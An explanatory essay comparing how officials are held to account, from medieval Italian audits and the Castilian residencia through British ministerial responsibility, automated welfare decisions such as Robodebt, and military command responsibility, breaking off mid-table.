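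The auditors gave judgment on 28 September, about a month after they had started. They imposed fines for 53 of the 111 complaints and a death sentence for one. They acquitted the accused on the rest, either because they found no guilt or because the accused proved that they had already paid what they owed. An official who had wronged a private person paid part of the fine to the victim and part to the treasury. Fines were larger when the city had complained, and the treasury kept them. Splitting a fine lets the penalty exceed the victim's loss, as deterrence usually requires, without overpaying the victim.

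The lord of Milan could influence nearly every stage of the audit. He had appointed Spinola, and his wife had appointed the chief auditor. On 9 September, while the case was still open, he gave Spinola and the household written permission to leave Reggio and come to him. The city's statutes required them to stay until the judgment, and Spinola had personally promised the auditors that he would.

The panel convicted him anyway. Fornasiero thinks the heavy sentence on a member of the lord's own circle reflects Visconti's severity and the impartiality he demanded from his officials. Storti's work suggests a less flattering motive, because a city's satisfaction with its podestà strongly affected how willingly it accepted the lord who had sent him. Visconti could gain goodwill by allowing the conviction of an unpopular governor. The similar audits of 1382 and 1384 both ended in acquittal, so a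 conviction was not inevitable.

### Perugia, Bologna and the lords

The audit looks quick and fairly strict in the Spinola case. But Geltner (2017), in *Fighting Corruption in the Italian City-State*, studied court and administrative records from fourteenth-century Perugia and found the audit there complex, inherently biased, and often slow and ineffectual. He argues that it could conceal as much as it revealed about how the city worked. His conclusion deserves more weight than a single register from Reggio because it rests on a much larger body of records.

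None of the proceedings in Bologna's surviving audit files is complete, so Loss relies on chronicles and criminal trials. These at least show that the public cared about the audit. In 1289 the podestà Antonio da Fissiraga refused to undergo it, and a crowd dragged him into the main square and threw stones at him, although nobody seems to have suspected him of anything beforehand. The auditors then examined his household and acquitted them all.

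Some of the penalties were substantial. Auditors fined one podestà 105 pounds in 1315. A few decades earlier, 100 pounds would have bought a large house in the city centre. Another official, Ziappo, was fined 11,000 pounds and went to prison. But chroniclers recorded extraordinary events, so we can learn little from these cases about what usually happened to officials when their terms ended.

The people in power also changed the audit to suit themselves. In 1288, when the guilds and their armed societies dominated Bologna, they replaced the audit committee with a judge who had ties to their party. Loss reads this partly as a way to speed up cases and partly as a veiled threat to any official who might act against the guilds.

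Later rulers stopped using the audit. A papal legate, Bertrando del Poggetto, governed Bologna from 1327 to 1334 without auditing his officials. One chronicler, who otherwise thought him a good lord, reported a belief that this was the main reason for his fall. The statutes of 1335 still left the audit out, and Taddeo Pepoli kept them with small changes when he seized power two years later. Loss suggests that once a lord picked the officials himself, examining their conduct came too close to questioning his own.

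The Visconti of Milan kept the audit but could decide in advance what it would cover. A podestà normally had to follow the city's laws, and auditors could punish him for exceeding them. Storti shows that the lord could protect a podestà by granting him discretionary powers that overrode those laws. On 8 October 1385, a decree allowed the podestà of Milan to choose any penalty for insulting the lord. Six days later, his court sentenced Isola da Garbagnate to have her tongue cut out and to be whipped around the city. If anyone raised her case at his audit, the podestà could cite the decree.

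### Castile and its empire

Castile's version was called the *juicio de residencia*, or trial of residence, because the official had to stay where he had served. *El juicio de residencia en Castilla e Indias en el Antiguo Régimen* (Heredia López, 2022) traces it to the *Siete Partidas*, a thirteenth-century law code whose drafters used a Roman law of 478 and knew about the Italian audits. A judge taking up a post had to swear an oath and provide guarantors. When he left it, he had to stay for 50 days and answer in person anyone who claimed he had harmed them. The court could also hear testimony from his subordinates, whose jobs he no longer controlled.

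For two centuries the trial existed mostly in theory. Historians have found one in 1310 and no trace of another until 1348, when a new law revived the procedure but let officials answer through a representative. The cities kept complaining that this let their governors escape. In the early fifteenth century the trial became attached to the *corregidor*, the royal governor of a city, and to his assistants. The Catholic Monarchs, Isabella and Ferdinand, tightened the rules in 1480, and their officials held more than thirty trials in 1490 alone. A decree of 1500 gave the name "judge of residence" to the technically trained commissioners the monarchs chose to conduct these trials.

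Auditing assistants as well as officials let victims pursue the person who had wronged them. Unlike vicarious liability, this helps a victim only if the assistant has money or a guarantor.

Benjamín González Alonso, a leading historian of the trial, links its adoption to the growth of royal power. He notes that the trial compensated subjects and also gave the Crown information about its officials, their accounts and the places they governed. María Ángeles Martín Romera has argued more recently that the system after 1480 was also a concession to the cities, because they had long wanted it and helped shape it. The two accounts are compatible, since a king who cannot watch a distant governor and a city that cannot dismiss him both gain from having complaints heard when he leaves.

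The Crown needed such information most in the Americas, where orders and reports took months to cross the ocean. The judge there, who was often the official's successor, questioned witnesses in secret and also heard public complaints. The Council of the Indies in Spain could then review the sentence. Distance hampered the trials too. The Crown sent Luis Ponce de León to examine Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, but Ponce de León died within weeks of arriving in July 1526. Other officials took up the case in 1529, but it never reached a final verdict.

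Historians disagree about how well the residencia worked. The Spanish monarchy used it more regularly than any other check on its officials, and the cities fought for it, which suggests they thought it was worth having. But the Marquis of Montesclaros, an early seventeenth-century viceroy of Peru, reportedly compared the Crown's inspections of its officials to whirlwinds in a town square, which only blow dust and straw onto people's heads. According to Heredia López, some recent historians study the residencia as a ritual that connected local society with the central power, which it could do without making anyone more honest. To show that it deterred abuse, historians would have to compare officials who expected a trial with similar officials who did not, rather than just count trials or convictions.

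### What gave an audit force

An auditor who arrives after 28 months depends heavily on what people wrote down at the time. Italian officials could use their registers to prove that they had acted properly, and auditors expected those registers to be complete. This gave dishonest officials a reason to tamper with them. In 1312 a Bolognese court tried Milanetus Martini, a notary who recorded dealings in the city's grain, on a charge of tearing pages out of a register and replacing them with blank ones. An audit therefore has to treat a missing record as an offence in itself, because otherwise the officials who wrote down the least would be the safest. De Putis did so at Reggio when he accused Spinola of failing to record fines.

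The threat of losing money helped keep an official in town for his audit. Bologna's statutes of 1250–67 required certain supervisors to own or put up 500 pounds, which the city could confiscate. But the heaviest fine was 1,000 pounds, so a supervisor who expected it could save 500 by fleeing. Reputation also discouraged flight. A podestà moved from city to city, and Storti notes that he depended on the name he had made in earlier posts, so fleeing could end his career. Even so, Ottolino Lordo fled Bologna during his audit, and the auditors could only sentence him to death in his absence. Guarantors were a better safeguard, since the city could still collect from them after the official had gone.

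Keeping the auditors independent was harder. Reggio's statutes required them to be chosen by lottery, barred the podestà from contact with councillors and citizens during the audit, and fined him 200 pounds if he got anyone to propose his acquittal to the council. These rules protected the auditors from the podestà, but not from the lord who had appointed him. Visconti's letter of 9 September excused Spinola from another of the city's rules, the duty to stay until the judgment. When one person chooses both the official and the auditor, the audit can still catch officials who displease him, but it is a poor check on those who carry out his wishes.

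Complainants also needed protection, and Bologna came to offer them more of it. The statutes of 1250–67 encouraged people to report officials, often for a reward, but banned anonymous complaints and required complainants to guarantee that their accusations were true. By 1288 the city had put a chest for secret denunciations in front of the podestà's palace. Secrecy helps people who fear revenge, but it also makes lying safer. The Reggio auditors guarded against false complaints by hearing witnesses and giving the defence a copy of each complaint, and they still found grounds for a penalty in about half the complaints.

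These audits took place only once an official left office. Officials at Reggio were supposed to change every six months, but Spinola's successor, Berardo Maggi, governed from 1374 to 1382. Anyone he wronged in his first year had to wait about eight years for an audit, and by then witnesses might have died or moved away.

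## Ministers who answer for decisions their departments make

A British minister faces questions while still in office, in any week that Parliament sits, whereas a podestà was audited once, after he had left office. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* (2012) describes the convention behind this, *individual ministerial responsibility*, under which civil servants account to their minister and the minister accounts to Parliament for everything the department does or fails to do. The convention was unwritten until 1997, when both Houses passed resolutions stating it. Any penalty is political, so a minister may lose the job but does not have to pay the people the department has harmed.

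### Whose decision it is

Acts of Parliament give most powers to ministers by title. Read literally, they would require the Secretary of State to decide every visa application and benefit claim personally. A benefits office manager who signed 2,000 decisions a day would have 14 seconds for each, and a minister would have far less.

The Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The government had requisitioned a company's factory during the war, and the company objected that an assistant secretary, a civil servant, had made the decision when the law gave that power to a minister. The court rejected the argument. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* quotes the presiding judge, Lord Greene, as saying that "responsible officials of the department" normally exercise ministers' powers under their authority. He added that public business could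 not go on otherwise.

Under the Carltona rule, an official's decision is the minister's own, whereas someone who delegates a power can say that the delegate made the decision. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) cites a later judgment that calls the official the minister's "alter ego". The rule also goes further than vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for a wrong that remains the employee's. Lord Greene justified the rule on the ground that a minister who left an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for that choice in Parliament. The courts therefore let ministers leave decisions to officials partly because they expect Parliament to hold ministers to account, and the rule loses much of its justification if Parliament fails to do so.

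Ministers must still make some decisions personally. In 1973 a minister of state, junior to the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, signed an order detaining the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial. Adams twice tried to escape, and courts convicted him for it in 1975. Government papers released about thirty years later indicated that the Secretary of State had never considered Adams's case. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the Secretary of State had to consider it personally, so the detention and the convictions were unlawful. Lord Kerr relied on the wording and structure of the legislation and on how serious it is to detain someone without trial.

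Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. In *Escape from Carltona* (Administrative Law Matters, 2020), Paul Daly thought the ruling was consistent with earlier cases and unlikely to have large effects. The think tank Policy Exchange argued that the judges had misunderstood how government works. Ministers were worried enough to act, and in 2023 Parliament passed two sections designed to reverse the ruling retrospectively. Ministers can decide cases in person when the decisions are few and grave, as with detention, but if they had to decide benefit claims this way, they would do little more than sign the decisions.

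In *United States v Arthrex* (2021), the US Supreme Court required that a senior official be able to review patent judges' decisions, but not that the official review every one. More than 200 administrative judges at the Patent Office could cancel patents, and nobody above them in the executive branch could review their decisions. Arthrex, a maker of surgical devices, lost a patent this way. The Court held by five votes to four that the arrangement was unconstitutional, because only officers whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent may make final decisions for the executive branch. As a remedy, it gave the Director of the Patent Office, who is such an officer, the power to review the judges' decisions at the Director's discretion.

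Arthrex then asked for a review. The post of Director was vacant, so the Commissioner for Patents, whom the Senate had not confirmed, denied the request. An appeal court upheld the denial in 2022. A power of review lets a superior correct a bad decision, but the superior must first hear about it. People who lose benefits are less likely than companies that lose patents to have lawyers who will ask for a review.

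### Crichel Down

The best-known British resignation under the convention concerned 725 acres of Dorset farmland. The Air Ministry bought the land, at Crichel Down, from three owners before the Second World War to use as a bombing range. The Ministry of Agriculture took it over in 1950, when the Air Ministry no longer needed it. In June 1952 Commander Marten, whose wife was an heir to one of the owners, asked for her family's part back.

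Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates, contains the minister's own account. Sir Thomas Dugdale consulted the independent Agricultural Land Commission, which advised that the land would produce more food as a single farm. A junior minister he sent to see the land agreed. Dugdale then refused Marten's request and approved a sale to the Commissioners of Crown Lands, who managed the Crown's estates and had a tenant in mind. But other farmers had applied for the land and been promised that their applications would be considered. The people handling the sale did not learn of these promises until the Commissioners already felt bound to their tenant.

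A public inquiry found no corruption but criticized five civil servants. On 20 July 1954 Dugdale told the Commons that he accepted "full responsibility to Parliament for any mistakes and inefficiency of officials". He ended the speech by announcing his resignation.

Dugdale's resignation is a poor example of a minister giving up his career for his subordinates' mistakes. He told the House that he had the main facts before him when he made the central decision. George Brown, speaking for the opposition, pointed out that all three of the department's ministers had handled the matter and approved the outcome. The House of Lords Constitution Committee says that Dugdale also seemed to have lost the confidence of his own backbenchers, who disliked the ministry's policy. The inquiry had also named the officials whom the convention was supposed to keep out of public controversy.

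The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, closed the debate by distinguishing four situations.

| What the official did | What the minister must do |
|---|---|
| Carried out the minister's explicit order | Protect the official |
| Acted properly under the minister's policy | Protect and defend the official |
| Made a mistake or caused a delay that involved no important policy and no serious claim to individual rights | Accept responsibility, promise to correct the problem and shield the official from public criticism |
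| Did something reprehensible that the minister disapproved of and had not known about | Explain to Parliament what went wrong, without having to defend it |

Maxwell Fyfe did not say that a minister had to resign in any of these cases. His categories also do not cover an honest mistake that badly harms somebody's rights, such as when a caseworker misreads a date and leaves a widow without an income. The mistake is too serious for the third category, but the official has done nothing reprehensible enough for the fourth.

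MPs had objected that the state now did too much for any minister to keep track of. Maxwell Fyfe replied that ministers can issue standing instructions, including a rule that officials must bring them anything important, difficult or politically dangerous. Such a rule takes little of the minister's time, but it depends on a junior official recognizing the danger, and the promises to the other farmers may well have looked like routine correspondence.

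### How often ministers resign

Two years after Crichel Down, the political scientist S. E. Finer examined a century of British resignations and found only about twenty that Parliament had forced on individual ministers. He concluded that no convention required a minister to resign over a department's mistakes. Whether a minister resigned depended on how willing they were to go, how firm the prime minister was and how loudly their party demanded it.

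Later counts support him. Subrahmanyam, writing for the London School of Economics, tabulated 123 resignations between 1945 and 2007. Policy disagreements accounted for 68, and scandals and other reasons for 34. Only 21 followed errors or poor performance, about one every three years. Those 21 include resignations over ministers' own mistakes, so resignations over officials' errors must be rarer still.

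A count of resignations cannot show how often ministers survive similar failures, so *Ministerial Resignations 1945-97* (Dowding and Kang, 1998) also includes cases in which the minister stayed. *The Impact of Individual and Collective Performance on Ministerial Tenure* (Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding, 2009) covers the same period and lists 225 occasions when somebody publicly called for a minister to resign or severely criticized one. Almost half, 111, concerned an error by the minister or the department.

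In governments that lasted their full term, 70% of ministers who had faced no such call were still in office at the end, compared with 30% of those who had faced at least one. A first call multiplied a minister's risk of leaving at any given time by about 2.5, after allowing for differences between ministers and between governments. Criticism therefore seems to endanger a minister's career, but these figures combine scandals, policy disputes and errors, so they cannot show how much of the danger comes from officials' mistakes.

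The same study found that each further call for a resignation anywhere in the government lowered a minister's risk of losing office by between 3% and 18%, depending on the statistical model. Berlinski and colleagues infer that prime ministers judge ministers against one another. That is sensible if an outside shock, such as a recession, has hurt every department. It also means that a minister may survive a failure that would have ended their career when fewer of their colleagues faced calls to resign.

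Prime ministers have another reason to let a minister go. Dewan and Dowding found in *The corrective effect of ministerial resignations on government popularity* that a resignation wins back some of the support the government lost over the controversy. This gain doesn't depend on whether the minister could have prevented the controversy.

Australia, which inherited the convention, has a similar record. In *The Pattern of Forced Exits from the Ministry*, Dowding, Lewis and Packer (2012) counted calls for resignation that the press repeated over at least two days. Only 12 of these calls in about sixty years concerned departmental error. Financial scandals were the most likely to end in a resignation, and several ministers left office over their own errors. Ros Kelly, for instance, left in 1994 after approving a sports grant that her department considered ineligible and failing to keep proper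 records. Dowding, Lewis and Packer conclude that resigning over a department's failings was never really the tradition in Australia or in comparable systems.

British ministers have resigned more often in recent years, but the increase is weak evidence about the convention that ministers answer for their departments' decisions. The Institute for Government counts 48 resignations under Boris Johnson, 30 of them within five days in July 2022, when ministers were leaving in protest at him.

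### Whether the convention is a fiction

Margaret Hodge, who chaired the House of Commons committee that examines public spending, told the Lords committee that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention took shape. By 2012 it had about 34,000, even though the Ministry of Justice had taken over part of its work. She thought it was a mistake to assume that one minister could be accountable for them all.

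The Spectator (1967) had already compared the doctrine to a military system that held an officer responsible for stores he could not watch. The columnist remembered being responsible for blankets. When some went missing, he could cut one in half and fold the pieces to look like two, and he could use a few beers to persuade the equipment officer to overlook other gaps. People who must answer for losses they cannot prevent have good reason to hide them.

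Another complaint is that neither ministers nor officials are held responsible. Whittam Smith, in *Why don't ministers resign when things go wrong?*, describes what followed the botched payment of farm subsidies in England. The responsible minister, Margaret Beckett, became Foreign Secretary, and her most senior official moved to run another department. A parliamentary committee warned that a culture in which nobody was personally accountable for failure on this scale risked further failures.

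Some ministers have tried to narrow what they answer for. Michael Howard, a former Home Secretary, told the Lords committee that ministers are accountable for everything in their departments but not responsible for all of it. He had relied on a similar distinction in 1995, when he kept his own job but dismissed Derek Lewis, the head of the prison service, after a series of escapes. The problem is that the minister decides where the line falls, usually after something has gone wrong. Lewis complained that Howard had constantly interfered in the running of the prisons, for which he now denied responsibility.

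The Lords committee rejected the distinction and defended the convention on practical grounds. If a minister could decline a question because an official had made the decision, Parliament would learn nothing, and ministers would disown failures while taking credit for successes. In 2007 junior officials at the tax authority lost discs holding personal data on 25 million people. The authority's chairman resigned. The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, stayed in office but had to tell the Commons what had happened and what people should do about their bank accounts.

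The convention, then, seldom determines who loses office, but it still has some force in requiring ministers to explain what their departments did. Ban and Hill's finding that congressional hearings reduced improper payments suggests that questioning can improve administration even without a penalty. But ministers can explain only what their departments tell them, so a minister who has been told nothing will answer Parliament honestly without giving it any useful information.

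### The official who can ask for an order in writing

Accountability for public spending is stricter. Each British department has an *accounting officer*, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. That spending must be lawful, proper, feasible and good value for money. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Ministerial directions* gives a simpler test, which is whether the accounting officer could justify the activity if asked.

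An accounting officer who cannot justify a spending proposal must first tell the minister. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer asks for a formal written direction and carries it out. The direction goes to the state's auditor, and Parliament's spending committee does not blame the officer for obeying. According to the government's *Ministerial directions*, the default since 2011 has been to publish these directions, except on confidential matters.

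In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the accounting officer for overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia because the country could generate electricity more cheaply in other ways. The Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, overruled him and directed him in writing to pay. When the High Court ruled the funding unlawful three years later, the written direction showed that Hurd had known about the objection.

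This deals with a weakness of the general convention, which is that a minister can often truthfully say no one mentioned the problem. It also gives the official a personal reason to speak up, since anyone who stays silent keeps the blame.

It is harder to judge how often officials take that opportunity. The Institute for Government's *Sense of direction* counted 55 directions from 1990 to the middle of the 2010s, about two a year across the whole government, mostly over value for money. There may be so few because ministers usually drop a bad project when they hear that a direction would be needed, but it could also be that officials who must work with the minister every day are reluctant to ask. The count may also be incomplete for recent years, because the Treasury does not publish information about confidential directions, as it confirmed in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's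 *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

### When software chose the families and calculated the debts

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it from parents who turned out not to qualify. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill could have to return the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

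The model was used to select whom to investigate. The all-or-nothing repayments came from officials' interpretation of the law, an interpretation that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Replacing the model would therefore have spared some families an investigation, but it would not have made the repayments fairer.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo arguing that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and Parliament saw the memo only in 2020. The junior minister in charge, Menno Snel, had resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet followed in January 2021. This response was unusually severe. *In blunderland* (University of London, 2013) found no British government in modern times that had resigned over a domestic failing. But an election was already due two months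 later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won it and led the next government. Many parents waited years for their compensation.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, software calculated welfare debts. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Their average income would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. It would demand money back unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

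The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people this way. A manager in the benefits office might need three years of random checks to find a rare fault, but this fault was in the method, so a reviewer who knew the law could have found it in a single file. From 2017, several members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal the rulings, which stayed unpublished, and it kept sending the letters.

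A royal commission reported in 2023 that departmental lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet in 2015 said none was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who had brought the proposal, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison denies this. He became prime minister while the scheme was running, and no minister resigned over it. Something like the accounting officer's duty might have helped, because a senior official would have had to vouch for the scheme's legality or get an order to proceed anyway, though only if the official had been willing to ask for one.

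### Whether a program's output is a decision

The Carltona rule depends on responsible officials whom the minister can choose for their experience. A program is not an official, so the rule does not obviously cover its output. Legislators have sometimes settled this by statute. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the Secretary of State's decisions. Australian social security law treats the output of a program under the department head's control as the head's own decision.

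Without such a statute, the output may not count as anyone's decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter telling a taxpayer that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, and the tax office then said it had never agreed to waive the interest. The Federal Court found for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process, and nobody had done so about the interest. Justice Kerr, dissenting, argued that the legal idea of a decision had to change with the way authorities now make them.

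His view fits better with Carltona, under which a decision can be the minister's even if the minister never thought about it. It would be strange if an authority could disown a letter because none of its staff had thought about it either, especially as the recipient cannot tell how much thought went into it. Statutes like the British one avoid that result, but they settle only whose decision it is. Australia's provision, in force throughout Robodebt, could attribute a debt notice to the head of the department, but it could not make the debt lawful or ensure that anyone read the notice before it went out.

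## Military commanders: removal without fault and punishment for failing to supervise

British ministers seldom lose office over an official's mistake, but a US Navy captain whose ship collides with another usually loses the command, even if he was asleep at the time. The Navy can remove him without a trial or proof that he did anything wrong. A military commander can also go to prison for subordinates' crimes, but only if a court finds that he failed to supervise them. Courts have disagreed since 1945 about how much the commander must have known.

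### The captain answers for everything aboard

Under Navy Regulations, a captain's responsibility for the ship is "absolute". *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) traces the rule to the days when captains sailed over the horizon with written orders and no superior could reach them. A captain may go to bed and leave the ship to the officer of the deck, who runs the bridge during a watch. If that officer ignores the captain's orders and hits another ship, the captain is still accountable.

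The usual penalty is removal from command for "loss of confidence", an administrative step that tends to end a career. As with strict liability, the Navy doesn't have to prove what a careful captain would have done. Although a captain's responsibility is called "absolute", removal is not automatic, because a superior has to decide to use it. In 1988, for example, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes kept his command after the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a threat, although the ship's automated systems had correctly indicated a civilian aircraft.

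The most quoted defence of the rule followed the loss of the USS Hobson on the night of 26 April 1952. The Hobson was escorting the aircraft carrier Wasp across the Atlantic. When the carrier turned into the wind to land its aircraft, the Hobson turned across its bow, and the Wasp cut it in two. The Hobson sank in about four minutes and 176 men died, including its captain, William Tierney, who had commanded it for about five weeks. A court of inquiry blamed Tierney's order to turn left and cleared the captain of the Wasp.

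Less than three weeks after the collision, Vermont Royster wrote in the Wall Street Journal that it was cruel to hold well-intentioned men accountable in this way, but that the alternative was worse, because men stop trusting leaders who do not have to answer for what they do. Naval officers still cite his editorial. But the Hobson is a poor test of the rule, because Tierney gave the fatal order himself and a rule based on fault would also have held him responsible.

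### The collisions of 2017

The USS Fitzgerald collision is a better test of it. At about half past one in the morning on 17 June 2017, the destroyer was crossing busy shipping lanes near Japan while its captain, Bryce Benson, slept. Three vessels were approaching, and the Fitzgerald had to keep clear of all of them. The officer of the deck misidentified one, the container ship ACX Crystal, and held course. She realised the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven sailors. She had not called Benson, although Navy procedure required her to.

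Two months later, on 21 August, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore with its captain, Alfredo Sanchez, on the bridge. He saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and told another sailor to take over the speed. The crew unknowingly moved the steering to that sailor's station as well. The helmsman reported that he could no longer steer, and the ship turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC, killing ten sailors in the collision.

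| Who | Removal | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Benson, captain of the Fitzgerald | Lost command | Faced charges including negligent homicide and dereliction of duty; the Navy dropped them all by April 2019 and censured him |
| The Fitzgerald's officer of the deck | Held no command | Pleaded guilty to dereliction; lost half her pay for three months |
| Sanchez, captain of the McCain | Lost command | Pleaded guilty to dereliction; lost $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire |
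| The squadron, task force and fleet commanders above them | Lost command | None |

The Navy dropped the last charges against Benson after a judge disqualified the admiral overseeing the case, so no court decided whether Benson, who was asleep during the collision, was guilty. Pyle observes that the Navy has rarely succeeded in convicting captains for what their subordinates did. A collision is enough to justify removing a captain, but it doesn't prove that the captain failed to supervise adequately.

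Investigators found serious problems at levels of command above both captains. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 37% of the combat and seamanship certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired as of June 2017, more than five times the share two years earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the McCain collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and poor bridge procedures. It blamed the Fitzgerald collision mainly on the bridge team, but listed the Navy's handling of schedules, training and fatigue as a contributing cause.

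Critics of the rule fear that removing a captain makes such problems easier to ignore. A replacement captain takes over the same tired crew with the same expired certificates. Mike Junge, a professor at the Naval War College, argued that accountability should extend to decisions made ashore. In this case the Navy did remove officers at three higher levels, although Pyle says these officers had often protested the orders they were carrying out.

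Defenders can reply that most ships in the same fleet worked under the same pressures and did not collide. A captain chooses who stands watch at night, drills them, and can make it clear that nobody will suffer for waking him unnecessarily. The threat of removal gives him a reason to do all this without anyone having to inspect the bridge. This argument seems right for the things a captain controls, but it is much weaker for staffing and maintenance. Benson had been in command for only five weeks, so he had had little time to change even the habits of the watch.

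### Yamashita and the trials after 1945

*Command responsibility* is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. As early as 1474, a court in the Holy Roman Empire condemned Peter von Hagenbach for crimes that he had a duty as a knight to prevent. But few prosecutions succeeded until an American military commission tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita in Manila in 1945.

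Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before the American invasion. Over the following months, Japanese troops murdered tens of thousands of civilians and prisoners. Many of the victims died in Manila in February 1945, when Yamashita was in the mountains about 200 kilometres to the north. Most of the killers there were naval troops who had only recently come under his command and who stayed in the city after he ordered a withdrawal.

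He was charged with failing to control his troops and thereby permitting their crimes, so the prosecution did not have to show that he ordered the killings. The five generals on the commission sentenced him to death. They held that a commander could be criminally liable when such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them, but agreed that it would be absurd to call a commander a murderer because one soldier committed a murder.

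The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand in February 1946, by six votes to two. Chief Justice Stone wrote that a commander has a duty to take measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. The Court did not review the evidence against Yamashita. Pyle reads the ruling as a "should have known" test, but the Court did not state any standard of knowledge, which is one reason lawyers still argue about the ruling.

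Justice Murphy objected in dissent that nobody had accused Yamashita of ordering the crimes, condoning them or even knowing about them. He argued that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his army, then condemned him for losing that control. Justice Rutledge, the other dissenter, objected mainly to the trial. He wrote that the commission had admitted hearsay and written statements from witnesses whom the defence could not question, and had given the defence too little time to answer dozens of late accusations. Yamashita was hanged less than three weeks after the Court's decision.

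Murphy's argument has held up better than the conviction. In the terms used earlier, Yamashita had formal authority over the troops in Manila but may have had only nominal responsibility for what they did.

Later tribunals required more evidence of personal failure. The American judges who tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and other senior German officers in 1947 and 1948 said that an officer was guilty only if the crime was directly traceable to him or his failure to supervise amounted to criminal negligence. His place in the chain of command was not enough. Another American tribunal, which tried German generals for killing hostages in the Balkans, refused to let them plead ignorance of reports that had reached their headquarters or use their own failure to obtain full information as a defence.

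The Tokyo tribunal applied similar reasoning to a civilian. Koki Hirota was Japan's foreign minister during the massacre at Nanjing in 1937 and 1938. He received reports of the killings, asked the War Ministry about them and accepted its assurances, though the killings continued. The judges found him criminally negligent for not insisting that the cabinet act.

### Medina and the need for actual knowledge

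Under the US Army's 1956 manual on the law of war, commanders were responsible if they knew, or should have known from reports or other means, that their troops were about to commit war crimes. The Army did not apply that standard when it tried one of its officers in the best-known trial of the Vietnam War.

On 16 March 1968 Captain Ernest Medina's company killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers at My Lai. Medina was close by and in radio contact with his platoons, but he testified that he did not realise what they were doing until it was too late. At his court-martial in 1971, the judge told the jury that Medina was responsible for failing to intervene only if he actually knew that his men were killing civilians or were about to, and that being nearby was not enough. The jury acquitted him after about an hour. Another court-martial had already convicted one of his platoon leaders, William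 Calley, of murdering 22 people.

The requirement had some precedent in American military law. In *United States v Flaherty* (1953), a careless driver caused a crash that killed six soldiers. An army court convicted the senior passenger, but a review board overturned the conviction because he had not known that the driver was being criminally negligent. Such a rule protects a superior from punishment for what he could not have stopped, but it also means that a commander within earshot of a massacre is less likely to be punished if he doesn't investigate.

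### "Had reason to know" and "should have known"

The modern law comes mostly from the tribunal that the United Nations set up in 1993 for crimes in the former Yugoslavia. It first dealt fully with command responsibility in a case about the Čelebići prison camp, where Bosnian Muslim and Croat guards killed, tortured and raped Serb detainees in 1992. The trial judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, for failing to prevent or punish his guards' crimes. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a more senior figure in the area, because he had no command over the camp. The test was *effective control*, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A formal title helps to prove control but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

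The tribunal's statute required that the superior "knew or had reason to know". On appeal in 2001, the prosecution argued that this covered a commander who had neglected to find out. The judges disagreed, holding that information that would have put him on notice had to be available to him, though it could be quite general. A report that certain soldiers were violent, or had been drinking before a mission, might be enough, even if he had not read it.

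Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test for military commanders. A commander is guilty if

- the forces that committed the crimes were under his effective control,
- he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so,
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes or refer them to the authorities, and
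- the crimes resulted from his failure to exercise control properly.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that "should have known" requires commanders to take active steps to find out about crimes. In a 2009 decision, the court's judges said this duty applied whether or not any information about the crimes was available at the time. The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

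Two cases show the difference. In both, a colonel's soldiers are murdering prisoners. In the first, a doctor's report of suspicious injuries lies unread on the colonel's desk. In the second, no report exists because the colonel never arranged for anyone to send one.

| Standard | Unread report on the desk | No reporting system |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge (Medina) | Not met | Not met |
| "Must have known" (a common reading of Yamashita) | Met only if the murders are so widespread that ignorance is not believable | The same |
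| "Had reason to know" (Čelebići) | Met | Not met |
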